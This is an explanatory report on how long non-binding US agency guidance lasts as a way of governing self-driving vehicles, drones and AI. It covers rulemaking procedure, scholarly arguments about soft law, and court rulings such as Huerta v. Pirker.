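# How long non-binding agency guidance lasts as a way of governing self-driving vehicles, drones and AI

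## What agency guidance is and how it differs from a binding rule

Federal agencies in the United States regulate partly through binding rules, which have the force of law, and partly through guidance, meaning documents in which an agency states its view of the law, its policy or its advice without creating new legal duties. Guidance often comes before rules for a new technology, as it did for self-driving vehicles and small drones, and agencies have published a good deal of it on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2020. An agency can rewrite or cancel guidance much more easily than a rule, so anyone who plans around guidance has to guess how long it will last.

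The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety within the Department of Transportation (DOT), issued its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* in September 2016 and promised to update it regularly. Within a year, under a new president, it replaced the policy with a shorter document, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which it also promised to update regularly. That document was still NHTSA's latest safety guidance for developers in 2026, when the agency announced in *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* that it would write a successor.

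Scholars class agency guidance as soft law. Thierer (2020), in *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors*, reserves the term "hard law" for binding measures that officials formally issue under accepted procedures. Soft law lacks that enforceability, and Thierer's examples include agency guidance, workshops and industry codes of conduct. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* adopts law professor Gary Marchant's definition of soft law as frameworks that create substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. Agencies may still be able to enforce guidance indirectly, because most of those that issue it also hold binding powers over the same companies.

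### How an agency makes a binding rule

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets out the basic steps for making a binding rule in 5 U.S.C. 553. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* requires an agency to first publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, that cites the legal authority for the proposal and gives either its terms or a description of the issues. Congress has since added a requirement for a plain-language summary of at most 100 words, which appears in Justia's *2023 U.S. Code* (2023). The agency must then let interested people submit written data, views and arguments, consider what they send, and publish the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. The rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. In practice the statement is seldom concise, because courts expect an agency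 to answer every significant comment.

For significant rules, most agencies must also send their drafts to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), before publishing either the proposal or the final text. Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies submit final rules to both houses of Congress, and a major rule generally has to wait 60 days before taking effect. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that officials at four agencies were unsure which day the 60 days begin, and the Energy Department sets some effective dates at 75 days to be safe.

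People harmed by the rule can then sue. A court can strike the rule down if the agency exceeded the power Congress gave it, skipped a required step or reasoned arbitrarily. If the rule survives, the agency normally has to repeat the whole procedure to amend or repeal it, which is the main reason rules tend to outlast the officials who wrote them.

An agency may issue a binding rule without notice and comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Agencies used this exception for about 71 percent of the major interim final rules that GAO reviewed from January 2013 to January 2025, and most heavily during the pandemic.

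### How an agency issues guidance

Guidance rests on a different exception. Section 553(b)(A) exempts "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy" from notice and comment, and a later clause exempts them from the 30-day wait. An interpretive rule (the usual modern spelling) is guidance on how an agency reads a statute or regulation, while a policy statement is guidance on how the agency plans to use its discretion.

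The APA defines "rule" as an agency statement "designed to implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy". *Strengthening the Informational and Notice-Giving Functions of the Federal Register* (1976), from ACUS, the federal body that studies agency procedure, notes that a literal reading would cover almost anything an agency issues on law or policy. An interpretive rule is therefore a "rule" under the Act, but it does not bind anyone outside the agency. Courts decide whether a particular document amounts to binding law, and they have developed several tests for doing so.

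Under the exception, an agency can issue guidance with little more than a draft, approval from its lawyers and leadership, and a place to post it. Some procedural requirements can still apply. For example, the parts of NHTSA's 2016 policy that asked companies for safety data could not take effect until the agency completed a review under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits how much information the government may demand from the public.

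The exception does not stop an agency from consulting the public. Most of the 2016 policy took effect on publication, and NHTSA then took comments for 60 days and promised to address them in the next version. *Public Participation in the Adoption of Interpretive Rules and Policy Statements*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, had proposed much the same sequence as a compromise between the public's interest in being heard and the agency's interest in moving quickly. NHTSA plans to consult more extensively on the successor to its 2017 guidance, releasing draft chapters one at a time and taking comments for at least a year before combining them into a final document. That is a longer comment period than many binding rules get, although NHTSA is not required to take comments on its guidance.

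An agency that issues guidance instead of a rule gives up legal force. NHTSA described its 2017 guidance as "entirely voluntary, with no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism". To penalise a company, an agency has to prove that it breached a statute, a rule or an order, and departing from guidance does not in itself breach any of these.

### The forms guidance takes

Interpretive rules and policy statements are legal categories, but agencies publish them under many other names. One document can contain both, along with plain advice.

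Letters of interpretation are the narrowest form of guidance. A company asks NHTSA how a standard applies to its design, and the agency's Chief Counsel replies based on those facts. NHTSA warned in its 2016 policy that such a letter gives the agency's opinion as of the day it is signed, may not fit anyone else's situation, and cannot make a substantive change to the regulation it interprets. Policy statements apply more broadly. For example, an agency may announce that it will not enforce a requirement against some class of products, which is called enforcement discretion.

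The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft, including drones, relies heavily on advisory circulars. A circular typically describes one method the FAA will accept for complying with a binding regulation, and operators may propose another. The vehicle guidance of 2016 and 2017 had no binding rule to supplement, because no federal safety standard covered the performance of an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together do the whole task of driving.

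An agency can use an open letter to press an industry to change without accusing a particular company. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless vehicles that it expected them to "prioritize first responder interactions", after cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, calls the letter "a call to action rather than a binding rule". Fischer adds that NHTSA set no performance standard in the letter but warned that it would keep using its enforcement authority.

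Frameworks and strategies are the loosest form of guidance. The automated vehicle framework that NHTSA and DOT announced in April 2025 has three principles, on safety, regulatory barriers and commercial deployment. In September 2026 DOT followed it with *America Leads* (2026), a strategy for fiscal years 2026 to 2030 that covers highways, transit and trucking as well as cars. Companies mostly learn from a strategy what the department intends to do next, which may be more useful to them than advice on design. Brookings also counts explanatory blog posts and tweets from agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission as soft law.

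### The agencies and the powers they already hold

The weight of a guidance document depends a good deal on the agency's other powers. NHTSA's position is unusual because manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet its binding standards, the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and do not need its approval before a sale. In 2016 the agency acknowledged that there was no specific federal legal barrier to selling a self-driving vehicle with a conventional design that met the existing standards. NHTSA can, however, investigate a safety defect and order a recall even where no standard applies. It can also grant exemptions, which allow a departure from a standard, often with conditions. On most grounds, an exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year for up to two years, and the robotaxi company Zoox received one on those terms in July 2026.

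The FAA's default is the opposite. A commercial drone operator needs a rule, certificate or waiver that allows the flight, so an operation the agency has not considered remains prohibited unless the FAA acts.

The other agencies in this history hold very different powers:

- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, some software among them, before a company may sell them.
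- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) investigates job discrimination and can sue private employers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main statute it enforces, gives it no power to issue substantive binding rules, so guidance is as far as it can go there.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes binding rules on consumer lending, including credit discrimination, and enforces them.
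- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, whatever technology the business uses.
- OMB, besides reviewing rules, instructs other federal agencies on how to buy and use AI. Companies feel those instructions mainly as government suppliers.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurements and voluntary standards. It has no power to regulate AI developers.

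A device maker that ignores FDA guidance still needs the FDA to authorize its product, while a developer that ignores a NIST framework faces no consequences from NIST, even though the two documents may look alike.

### What can happen to a guidance document

At any time, a guidance document is in one of five conditions. It is in force if the agency still presents it as current. It is replaced if the agency has substituted newer guidance, as NHTSA did in 2017, and withdrawn if the agency has formally cancelled it without replacing it. It is codified if an agency or Congress has written its content into a binding rule or a statute. NHTSA said in 2016 that it might later propose to make parts of its policy mandatory. Guidance is dormant if the agency has stopped updating, citing or applying it but no one has cancelled it.

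Dormancy is the hardest of these to establish. A withdrawal has a date and usually a notice, but the only sign of dormancy is that the agency has stopped mentioning the document, and it may still consider the document sound after three years without mentioning it.

New guidance does not always fully replace earlier guidance. NHTSA said that DOT's next vehicle guidance, AV 3.0, built on the 2017 document without replacing it, so both were in force at once. The status of the 2017 document is less clear under the 2026 strategy. According to Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, the strategy supersedes DOT's series of policy statements going back to 2016, yet it lists a successor to the 2017 guidance among the things NHTSA is still preparing. The most natural reading is that the department no longer treats the series as its policy, but NHTSA's technical advice to developers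 stands until the agency finishes the new version.

How long guidance formally lasts is also a poor measure of its practical effect. The 2017 guidance may have stayed in force for nine years because it served developers well, or because NHTSA never got around to rewriting it, and its formal status would be the same in either case. A company may also keep a safety practice long after the agency has withdrawn the document that recommended it, perhaps because its insurers or customers have come to expect it. Agency notices show a document's formal status, but judging its practical effect takes other evidence, such as what companies did and whether the agency applied the document in later decisions.

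### Why agencies start with guidance

NHTSA said in 2016 that it chose guidance over rulemaking "in order to speed the delivery of an initial regulatory framework". Rulemaking can take years. In 2009 GAO traced 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. These were case studies, so the average may not hold for rules in general. Research by the advocacy group Public Citizen, reported in Safety+Health magazine, found a lower average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules (broadly, those with an effect of $100 million a year or more), rising to 3.8 years for those that agencies finished in 2016. At that pace, a rule that a president's appointees begin in their second year may be left for the next administration to finish.

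White House review accounts for little of this time. *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), a post on the environmental-law blog Legal Planet, puts OIRA's average share at 5.8 percent of the total time for economically significant rules, or under three months of a four-year rulemaking. Much of the rest presumably goes to the agency's own research, drafting and analysis. Officials told GAO that two older statutes generally took the most resources to comply with: the Paperwork Reduction Act and the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which makes agencies study the effects of a rule on small businesses.

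Limited knowledge is probably the bigger obstacle to binding rules for self-driving vehicles. The law requires NHTSA's safety standards to be objective, so the agency needs a test that gives the same result whoever runs it. In 2017 it acknowledged that no single standard existed for measuring how a company handled a given element of safety design. Nine years later, Fischer reports, it was still preparing an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on ADS performance, a step that comes before a proposed rule. Guidance let NHTSA list the topics a careful developer should address without saying how well a vehicle had to perform.

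Thierer groups such difficulties under the "pacing problem", the inability of legal systems to adjust as fast as technology changes. Brookings accepts the argument for most software but makes an exception for autonomous vehicles, arguing that their failures kill people and that companies take about as long to develop them as agencies take to write rules. The long wait for an ADS standard gives that exception some support, since the cars took years to reach the public and the rule came even later.

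Once an agency has issued guidance, outsiders can do little to make it adopt a binding rule. Anyone may petition for one, but the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that courts will dismiss a suit to compel a rule if Congress left the decision to the agency's discretion, and that even when Congress required a rule, judges are usually reluctant to order it unless the statute sets a deadline.

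## Arguments for and against starting with guidance

Outsiders can rarely force an agency to replace its guidance with a binding rule, so how long the guidance lasts depends mostly on what the agency and its later leaders want. Legal scholars disagree about whether starting with guidance is wise, and their arguments imply very different lifetimes for it. Some forecast the lifetime outright, while others argue only about what agencies should do, from premises that imply a forecast.

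### A choice in year one

To compare the arguments, suppose that in January of year one an agency faces a new product, such as a delivery robot, that its staff do not yet understand well. It can publish guidance within the year or start work on a binding rule. A presidential election falls in November of year three, and appointees of the other party take over the agency the following January.

At GAO's average of four years, a rule on the robots would come out at the end of year four, almost a year after the new appointees arrived. At Public Citizen's average of 2.4 years, it would come out around May of year three, about six months before the election.

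A few months could decide whether a rule survives a change of administration. New appointees can stop work on an unfinished proposal, but they cannot drop a finished rule as easily. Finished rules from the last months before an election have weaker protection, because the Congressional Review Act lets a new Congress cancel them by simple majorities if the president agrees. A rule finished in May of an election year would probably escape cancellation this way, but one delayed until September would not. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both ran short of time on automated vehicles. Each proposed a regulatory framework in its last days, which left any final decision to the next president (Marchant, Martins and Gupta, 2026, *The Hard Law-Soft Law Nexus*).

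Finished rules seem to last. In *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, Bressman and Stack (2025) studied two decades of regulations that the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, had upheld. Agencies seldom reversed the readings of statutes behind them. The sample leaves out rules that the court struck down and proposals that agencies never finished, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that a rule an agency has just begun will last.

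Guidance on the robots would be in force by the end of year one, about two years before the election. The new appointees could then withdraw it in their first week, replace it or leave it alone.

### Warnings while an industry is unsettled

*Agency Threats* (Wu, 2011) defends the use of threats, which most legal writers treat as a symptom of a broken rulemaking process. A threat is a warning letter, speech, interpretation or private meeting in which an agency signals that it may act against some conduct. Wu argues that because the facts in a new industry are unclear and keep changing, a rule would fix the agency's guesses in place for a long time, and lawsuits over the rule would prolong the uncertainty. If the agency did nothing, the public would have no oversight while the industry took shape. A threat lets the agency influence companies while it is still learning about the industry.

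Wu limits the argument to periods of "high uncertainty" and finds informal methods much harder to justify in settled industries. Guidance should therefore last about as long as the uncertainty, then be replaced by a rule, or lapse if no problem has emerged. In the example, the agency would issue its warnings in year one and start writing a rule in year three only if robot designs and business models had settled by then.

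The election would probably matter a good deal in practice, though this reasoning leaves it out because a change of president does not settle an industry. A warning works only if companies expect the agency to follow through, and by the middle of year three a robot maker may prefer to wait for the next administration.

Wu's main example comes from internet regulation. In 2004 Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told the industry in a speech to respect four freedoms of internet users, including the freedom to use the applications they chose. The next year the FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls, and closed the case in return for a $15,000 payment. According to Brito (2014), in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, the FCC adopted a policy statement in 2005 based largely on the speech,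 enforced it against the cable company Comcast in 2008, lost in court in 2010 and issued similar binding rules later that year. The informal phase lasted six years and continued through a change of president. That fits Wu's expectation fairly well, although it is hard to say that the industry had settled by 2010.

Brito thinks Wu offers a false choice between a rule and nothing. An agency short of facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops or investigate, and it can start a rulemaking and stop if it finds no need for one. The FCC opened an inquiry in 2007, and Brito argues that it could have done so in place of Powell's speech. Brito seems right that an agency can gather facts in these ways. But Wu's reason for using threats is to change what companies do in the meantime, and an inquiry does not do that.

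An agency that gave up guidance would not necessarily write a rule instead. Franklin (2010), in *Legislative Rules, Nonlegislative Rules, and the Perils of the Short Cut*, warns that if general policy becomes too burdensome to make, agencies may decide matters one case at a time, which gives companies less notice and the public less chance to take part. The robot maker would then not learn the agency's view until it was investigated.

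Wu's argument leaves out much agency guidance, because it excludes "mere policy guidelines" that carry no warning of agency action. In *DOT's Driverless Cars Guidance* (2016), Thierer pointed out that NHTSA kept calling its 2016 vehicle policy voluntary while raising the possibility of making parts of it mandatory, and he classed the policy as an agency threat. The 2017 replacement carried much less of a warning. By Wu's reasoning, the 2016 policy should have influenced companies more than its replacement did, but only for the one year it lasted.

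### Rulemaking that cannot keep up

In *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), Hagemann, Skees and Thierer predict that soft law will become "the new norm for a great many technologies and industry sectors". Their main premise is that cheap sensors, software and wireless networks are making older sectors such as cars, aviation and medicine change as fast as the computer industry, and that the law cannot keep up. They also find that informal methods are already the dominant way of governing new technology in the United States, "for better or worse", so their forecast does not depend on approving of the trend.

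Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, gives reasons to doubt that rulemaking will become faster. Congress has little staff and many competing priorities, so it delegates hard questions to agencies, which are also overwhelmed. Michael Huerta, who then led the FAA, complained in a 2016 speech on drones that innovation "moves at the speed of imagination" while government moves at its own speed. Thierer adds that rules become outdated after agencies make them, and cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that agencies had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations and had updated another 17 percent only once. Those figures don't show how many of the rules needed updating.

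Thierer calls soft law a "second-best option". In 2016 Thierer had described it as arbitrary and open-ended, but probably better than a system in which companies need permission to experiment.

The weakest part of the argument is the inference that agencies issue guidance to avoid slow rulemaking. In the first large-scale analysis of the question, Raso (2010) concluded that agencies do not often do this. An agency may instead choose guidance because it does not know enough to write a rule, in which case a faster procedure would not change its choice.

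If Hagemann and colleagues are right, each document should soon become outdated as the technology changes, and the agency should keep issuing new ones without ever adopting a rule. In the example, the agency would publish a first version in year one and a second in year three. The new appointees would publish a third with a different emphasis, and the robots would still have no binding standard of their own in year ten.

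In *Continuing DOT’s Automated Vehicle Soft-Law Approach Will Encourage Innovation and Promote Safety*, a comment filed with the department, Skees and Mitchell (2018) observed that the numbering of DOT's early vehicle guidance suggested regular updates, like new versions of software. They welcomed the approach and credited it with giving innovators and investors more certainty, but they also asked how often new versions would appear and how anyone would know which version was final. Those questions are in tension with their praise, because investors can rely on guidance only for as long as they expect the current version to last.

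Guidance also needs some means of influencing companies. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* describes a worldwide review of soft-law programs, about two-thirds of which had no public mechanism for ensuring that their commitments were met. The more effective programs had credible indirect enforcement and were seen as legitimate. Thierer (2022) similarly says that soft law operates "in the shadow of hard law", backed by remedies such as product recalls and lawsuits.

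### Temporary guidance that becomes permanent

Defenders and critics of guidance often assume it is short-lived. The Federation of American Scientists, writing about AI, compares soft law to sandcastles, which are quick to build but do not last forever, and hard law to skyscrapers. In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, Cortez (2014) worries instead that guidance meant to be temporary will stay in place long after it has stopped being useful.

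Cortez accepts Wu's starting point, in which an agency responds with informal warnings to a product that falls within its jurisdiction but fits its existing rules badly. But Cortez doubts that the agency will move beyond warnings when the industry settles. A flexible first position can "calcify" into a weak default, and it usually takes an outside shock, such as a disaster, to overcome the agency's inertia. Plausible reasons for the inertia are that companies design their products around the guidance, the staff who wrote it move to other work, and no deadline requires anyone to reopen the question.

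In the example, the agency publishes guidance in year one and intends to revisit it. Nothing goes badly wrong in years two and three. New appointees then have other priorities, and in year ten the guidance still describes the robots of year one. The agency writes a rule only after a serious accident, and may do so in a hurry.

As evidence, the article contrasts the FDA, which relied on informal statements about software in medical devices for about 25 years, with the FCC, which moved from its chairman's speech to binding rules. Cortez recommends the FCC's course, using threats only for a short time before taking binding action.

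As Reason magazine recounts, a court mostly vacated the FCC's 2010 rules in January 2014, the year Cortez's article appeared. The binding rules had lasted about three years, half as long as the informal phase before them. This shows that codifying guidance makes it durable only if the agency has the legal authority to issue the rule. An agency can use guidance for years before a court examines that authority. The ruling does not refute Cortez's argument about inertia.

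Cortez also suggests that agencies worried about acting too early could experiment with timing rules and alternative enforcement methods. An expiry date is one such rule. If the robot guidance lapsed at the end of year four, someone would have to decide what came next. But the new appointees might let it lapse without replacing it, which would leave the public with less protection than an outdated document would give.

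Cortez and Hagemann et al. both expect guidance to last without a rule replacing it, but they disagree about whether the agency keeps it up to date. A long series of revisions would support Hagemann et al., while a single old, unrevised document would support Cortez.

### Who gets to shape guidance

Another objection is that the public has no right to comment on most guidance, which matters if guidance works much like a rule. Mendelson (2006), in *Guidance Documents and Regulatory Beneficiaries*, observes that guidance often changes companies' behaviour significantly even though agencies say it is not binding. Agencies also increasingly say that they will usually follow it themselves. Parrillo, in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, describes the related complaint that agencies follow guidance rigidly and so press companies to do the same.

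Mendelson's main concern, developed further in a 2007 article, is for regulatory beneficiaries, such as consumers and employees, who gain when an agency enforces rules against someone else. They are numerous and poorly organised, while agencies tend to use the companies they regulate, which they already know, as a "sounding board for policy development". An agency issuing guidance can consult only those it chooses, because it does not have to go through notice and comment, which would oblige it to hear everyone.

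Franklin, drawing on Mendelson's article, explains why courts seldom make up for this. A company that objects to strict guidance can wait until the agency enforces the underlying law and then argue that the agency has misread it. When guidance is lenient, the agency follows it by not enforcing the law. Courts generally will not review that decision, so the people who bear the risk may never have a case to bring.

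Franklin gives the example of the FDA's announcement that it would act only against corn containing at least 20 parts per billion of aflatoxin, a toxin that moulds produce. A consumer group thought the FDA was failing in its duty. The group could not have sued later over each shipment that the FDA let pass, so its only real chance was to challenge the announcement, which it did successfully in 1987. Doctrines on who may sue and when often rule out such challenges.

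Neither Mendelson nor Franklin says how long guidance lasts, but the argument implies that it depends on whom the guidance favours. Lenient guidance should last, because the people with reason to object have little access to the agency or the courts, while strict guidance should be less stable because companies have access to both. In the example, the agency consults five robot makers in year one and announces that it will not act against robots below a certain weight. Pedestrians' groups learn of this when the guidance is published. They can write to the agency or try to persuade the next president's team, but no procedure obliges anyone to answer them.

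In 2007, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a bulletin telling agencies to accept comments on significant guidance. Franklin expected little from it, because agencies need not respond to the comments and answer only to OMB for violations. For much of the guidance the bulletin covers, an agency can also comply by seeking comments from a small group of companies it already knows. Companies can also dominate the comment period for a binding rule, since they can pay for lawyers and studies, so notice and comment would probably reduce their advantage but not eliminate it.

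Open comment can nevertheless bring out views that an agency would otherwise miss. Marchant and colleagues read the comments on the two late proposals for automated vehicles and found that about half the respondents firmly favoured hard law, while the other half favoured soft law just as firmly. An agency that had consulted only the developers would presumably have heard much less support for binding rules. Many respondents also supported combining hard and soft law, which Marchant and colleagues consider the most promising direction. The agency in the example could do this too, for instance by making a short rule that robot makers must report collisions and leaving design to guidance.

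### What new appointees do with old guidance

The usual political argument is that a new administration can cancel guidance that an earlier one issued on its own. *Regulatory delay across administrations* notes that presidents can rescind their predecessors' unilateral acts "with the stroke of a pen". The first Trump administration's limits on guidance lasted about 15 months before the next administration cancelled them. An executive order of October 2019 had required new procedures for guidance. The Regulatory Review's *President Trump’s Regulatory Process Changes Will Not Stick* predicted that the policy would not survive a new administration, and, as Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking* (2026) recounts, an executive order reversed it in 2021.

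Officials need a reason to cancel guidance, even though cancelling it is easy. Leaving it on an agency's website takes almost no effort, while withdrawing it takes staff time, raises questions about what will replace it, and may draw complaints from companies that like it. New appointees have limited attention and will probably focus on documents that their president campaigned against or that an industry has asked them to remove.

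Guidance can also have effects that outlast it. *Executive Action That Lasts* argues that presidents gain power over their successors by moving first, even when a successor can reverse the order. The Biden administration paused construction of the border wall in 2021, but the miles already built stayed up. If robot makers spent years one to three building their products and safety procedures around the guidance, the new appointees could cancel the document, but the industry would already have adapted to it.

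In the example, whether the guidance lasts depends on its content. If the agency used it to promise not to enforce some requirement, and the robot makers like it, the new appointees may well keep it even though the other party wrote it. If the agency used it to request safety data that the makers would rather not share, it could be gone by the summer of year four. The appointees may also reissue most of the text under a new title to take credit for it. The agency would then record a replacement, although little had changed for companies.

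A weakness of this reasoning is that it can explain any outcome after the fact. If guidance disappears, the explanation is that a signature was enough to cancel it, and if it survives, that it was easy to keep. The reasoning can predict an outcome only if the companies' attitude is known before the election, for example from their public comments when the guidance first appeared.

### Observations that would count against each argument

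The age of guidance is not enough to decide between these arguments. Guidance still in force after ten years fits Cortez's argument if the agency has neglected it, Mendelson's if it favours companies at the public's expense, and the political argument if it lasted only because keeping it took little effort. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether the technology has changed since the agency wrote the guidance, who wanted the guidance changed, and whether an accident happened before the agency made any rule.

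- If agencies replace guidance after elections when nothing about the industry has changed, or keep relying on it long after business models have settled, Wu's argument describes how agencies should behave better than how they do.
- Hagemann and colleagues would be wrong about a technology if the agency completed binding rules for its main uses and kept them current. A series of guidance documents that simply stopped would also count against them.
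- Cortez's claim about inertia would be in trouble if agencies regularly moved from guidance to rules without a disaster to prompt them, or revised their guidance on schedule. A major accident that changed nothing would count against the role Cortez gives to shocks.
- Mendelson's argument would lose force if consumer or labour groups often won changes to lenient guidance, or if strict guidance lasted as long as lenient guidance when companies opposed it.
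- The political argument fails if new administrations withdraw guidance that companies support as often as guidance they oppose. Finished rules should also survive a change of party more often than guidance on similar subjects, and if they do not, the ease of cancelling guidance matters less than most writers assume.

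## Court rulings on whether guidance binds and how it is withdrawn

Several of those arguments depend on the legal claims that an agency cannot enforce guidance as if it were a rule, that outsiders can seldom challenge it, and that new appointees can cancel it with a signature. Courts have mostly agreed with these claims, but the exceptions matter to any company deciding how much to rely on a guidance document in its planning.

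### Telling guidance from a rule

The dispute usually begins when a company argues that a document the agency calls guidance is really a binding rule, and is invalid because the agency skipped notice and comment. The APA exempts interpretive rules and policy statements from that process but defines neither. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged the long debate over what an interpretive rule is but declined to resolve it. Most of the tests courts use come from the D.C. Circuit.

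Pacific Gas & Electric v. Federal Power Commission (1974) arose from a natural gas shortage, during which the commission published its view of which customers pipelines should cut off first. The court accepted the document as a policy statement because the commission had not yet settled anyone's rights and would have to defend its priorities in each later case as though it had never published them. Under this test, a court asks whether the agency has left itself free to reach a different result.

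American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety and Health Administration (1993) concerns interpretive rules. Federal regulations already required mine operators to report diagnosed lung disease, and the agency sent out letters explaining that a chest X-ray with a certain score counted as a diagnosis. The court asked four questions:

- Without the document, would the agency lack an adequate legal basis for enforcing the duty?
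- Did the agency publish the document in the Code of Federal Regulations?
- Did the agency expressly invoke its power to make binding rules?
- Does the document effectively amend an existing binding rule?

If the answer to any of these is yes, the document is a binding rule and needs notice and comment. The letters passed, because the agency could have enforced the reporting regulation without them. (The D.C. Circuit has since given little weight to publication in the Code.)

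The question about legal basis is the hardest for an agency new to a technology. The mine agency had a regulation to interpret, but NHTSA had no standard for automated driving in 2016, so it would have struggled to present a compulsory safety report as a reading of existing law. Keeping the 2016 policy voluntary avoided the problem.

In Appalachian Power v. EPA (2000), the court set aside in full a 1998 guidance document from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that addressed how much emissions monitoring state officials should require in air-pollution permits. The document ended with a paragraph stating that it was only guidance and created no rights, which the court dismissed as boilerplate. The court concluded that the guidance was binding in practice because EPA staff treated it as controlling and led states and companies to believe that a permit would be invalid unless it followed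 the document.

An agency therefore can't protect a document just by labelling it voluntary, although the label helps if staff act accordingly. Strict guidance that officials apply firmly is most likely to fail in court. NHTSA's voluntary 2017 guidance would easily pass any of these tests, which is probably one reason it has lasted.

### Why much guidance never reaches a judge

Courts apply these tests only in cases they agree to hear. The APA generally allows a suit only over "final agency action", which the Supreme Court defined in Bennett v. Spear (1997). The agency must have finished making its decision, and the decision must determine someone's rights or obligations or have other legal consequences. In that case, ranchers challenged a wildlife agency's opinion on an irrigation project. The opinion met both conditions because it changed the legal position of the officials who ran the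 project.

Courts often decline to review informal agency documents. Judge Srinivasan (2016), writing for the D.C. Circuit, dismissed Southwest Airlines' challenge to a DOT letter about competition at a Dallas airport, partly because the department had not finished deciding the matter. The D.C. Circuit (2021), in an unpublished order, refused to review an FAA memo that moved an application by the company Winglet from one certification office to another, because the memo did not limit what the FAA could do later.

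The order cited Center for Auto Safety v. NHTSA (2006), which bears more directly on vehicles. In 1998 NHTSA told carmakers when it would accept a recall limited to certain regions, such as states where road salt corrodes parts. Two consumer groups challenged these guidelines, arguing that the law entitled owners everywhere to a repair. The D.C. Circuit held that the guidelines did not bind the agency and so were not final action that the groups could challenge in court. The groups would also have had little chance of challenging NHTSA's later decisions not to demand wider recalls, a problem Franklin warned of with lenient guidance.

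Texas EquuSearch v. FAA (2014) applied the same doctrine to a drone operator. EquuSearch, a volunteer group, used model aircraft with cameras to look for missing people. In early 2014 an FAA employee told the group by email that these flights were illegal without the agency's approval. The group petitioned the D.C. Circuit on 21 April, arguing that no regulation prohibited the flights, and the court dismissed the petition on 18 July, according to AINonline's *Appeals Court Dismisses Challenge of FAA's Drone Order* (2014). The order, quoted by Courthouse News, applied the usual rule against reviewing cases in which "an agency merely expresses its view of what the law requires". Holland & Knight's *D.C. Circuit Rejects Challenge to FAA's Drone Policy as Premature* (2014) notes that the group could still have challenged a formal cease-and-desist letter.

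Both sides claimed an advantage from the ruling. AVweb's *FAA Drone Warnings Not Legally Binding* reports that the government's lawyers, trying to keep the case out of court, had described the email as "the opinion of a subordinate agency employee". EquuSearch's lawyer concluded that no FAA directive now prevented the group from flying. But the FAA did not change its policy. In its statement on the ruling, reprinted in State Aviation Journal's *FAA Releases Statement on Texas Equusearch UAS Court Decision*, the agency said that only two operations had met its criteria for authorization, both limited to the Arctic. A cautious operator would still have stayed on the ground, even though no court had ruled on whether the FAA was right.

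### Huerta v. Pirker

One drone pilot, Raphael Pirker, did get a ruling, because the FAA tried to fine him. On 17 October 2011 he flew a Ritewing Zephyr, a small remote-controlled aircraft, around the University of Virginia to take photographs and video of the campus and medical center for a paying client. The FAA alleged that he flew at heights from 10 to 1,500 feet, through a tunnel with moving cars in it, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person who had to jump out of the way.

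In June 2013 the FAA assessed a $10,000 penalty against Pirker under a binding regulation, 14 C.F.R. 91.13(a), which prohibits operating "an aircraft in a careless or reckless manner" that endangers life or property. It did not accuse him of breaching guidance, although it had published a voluntary circular on model aircraft in 1981 and a policy notice on drones in 2007. Pirker replied that the Zephyr was a model aircraft and that the regulation did not cover models.

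The appeal went to an administrative law judge at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears appeals from FAA penalties. On 6 March 2014 Judge Patrick Geraghty dismissed the case. He reasoned that the FAA had excluded "model aircraft" from its definition of "aircraft" by writing separate advice for them, and that on the FAA's reading a person who threw a paper plane could face a penalty. According to Jones Day's *Administrator v. Pirker* (2014), he cited the FAA's own policy statements and internal memoranda in support, but rejected its published policy that the lenient treatment of models covered only non-commercial flying. In effect, he held the FAA to its old guidance and ignored the newer guidance that narrowed it.

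In *Huerta v. Pirker*, the full NTSB reversed the dismissal on 17 November 2014. It started from the statute, which defines an aircraft as anything made or used for flight. Neither that definition nor the FAA's similar one made an exception for models or for aircraft without a pilot on board. The board found that guidance had not created an exception either. In its 1981 circular, the FAA had encouraged voluntary safety practices without giving up its power to act against dangerous flying. At most, the FAA had recognized that some regulations might not sensibly apply to hobby flying.

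Pirker also cited a 2001 memorandum in which an FAA manager wrote that the regulations did not apply to model aircraft. The NTSB gave it no weight because the FAA did not appear to have distributed it to the public and the manager was not responsible for enforcement. The board accepted that the FAA could choose not to charge model aircraft operators, and that the circular implied such a practice, but not enforcing a regulation does not amend it.

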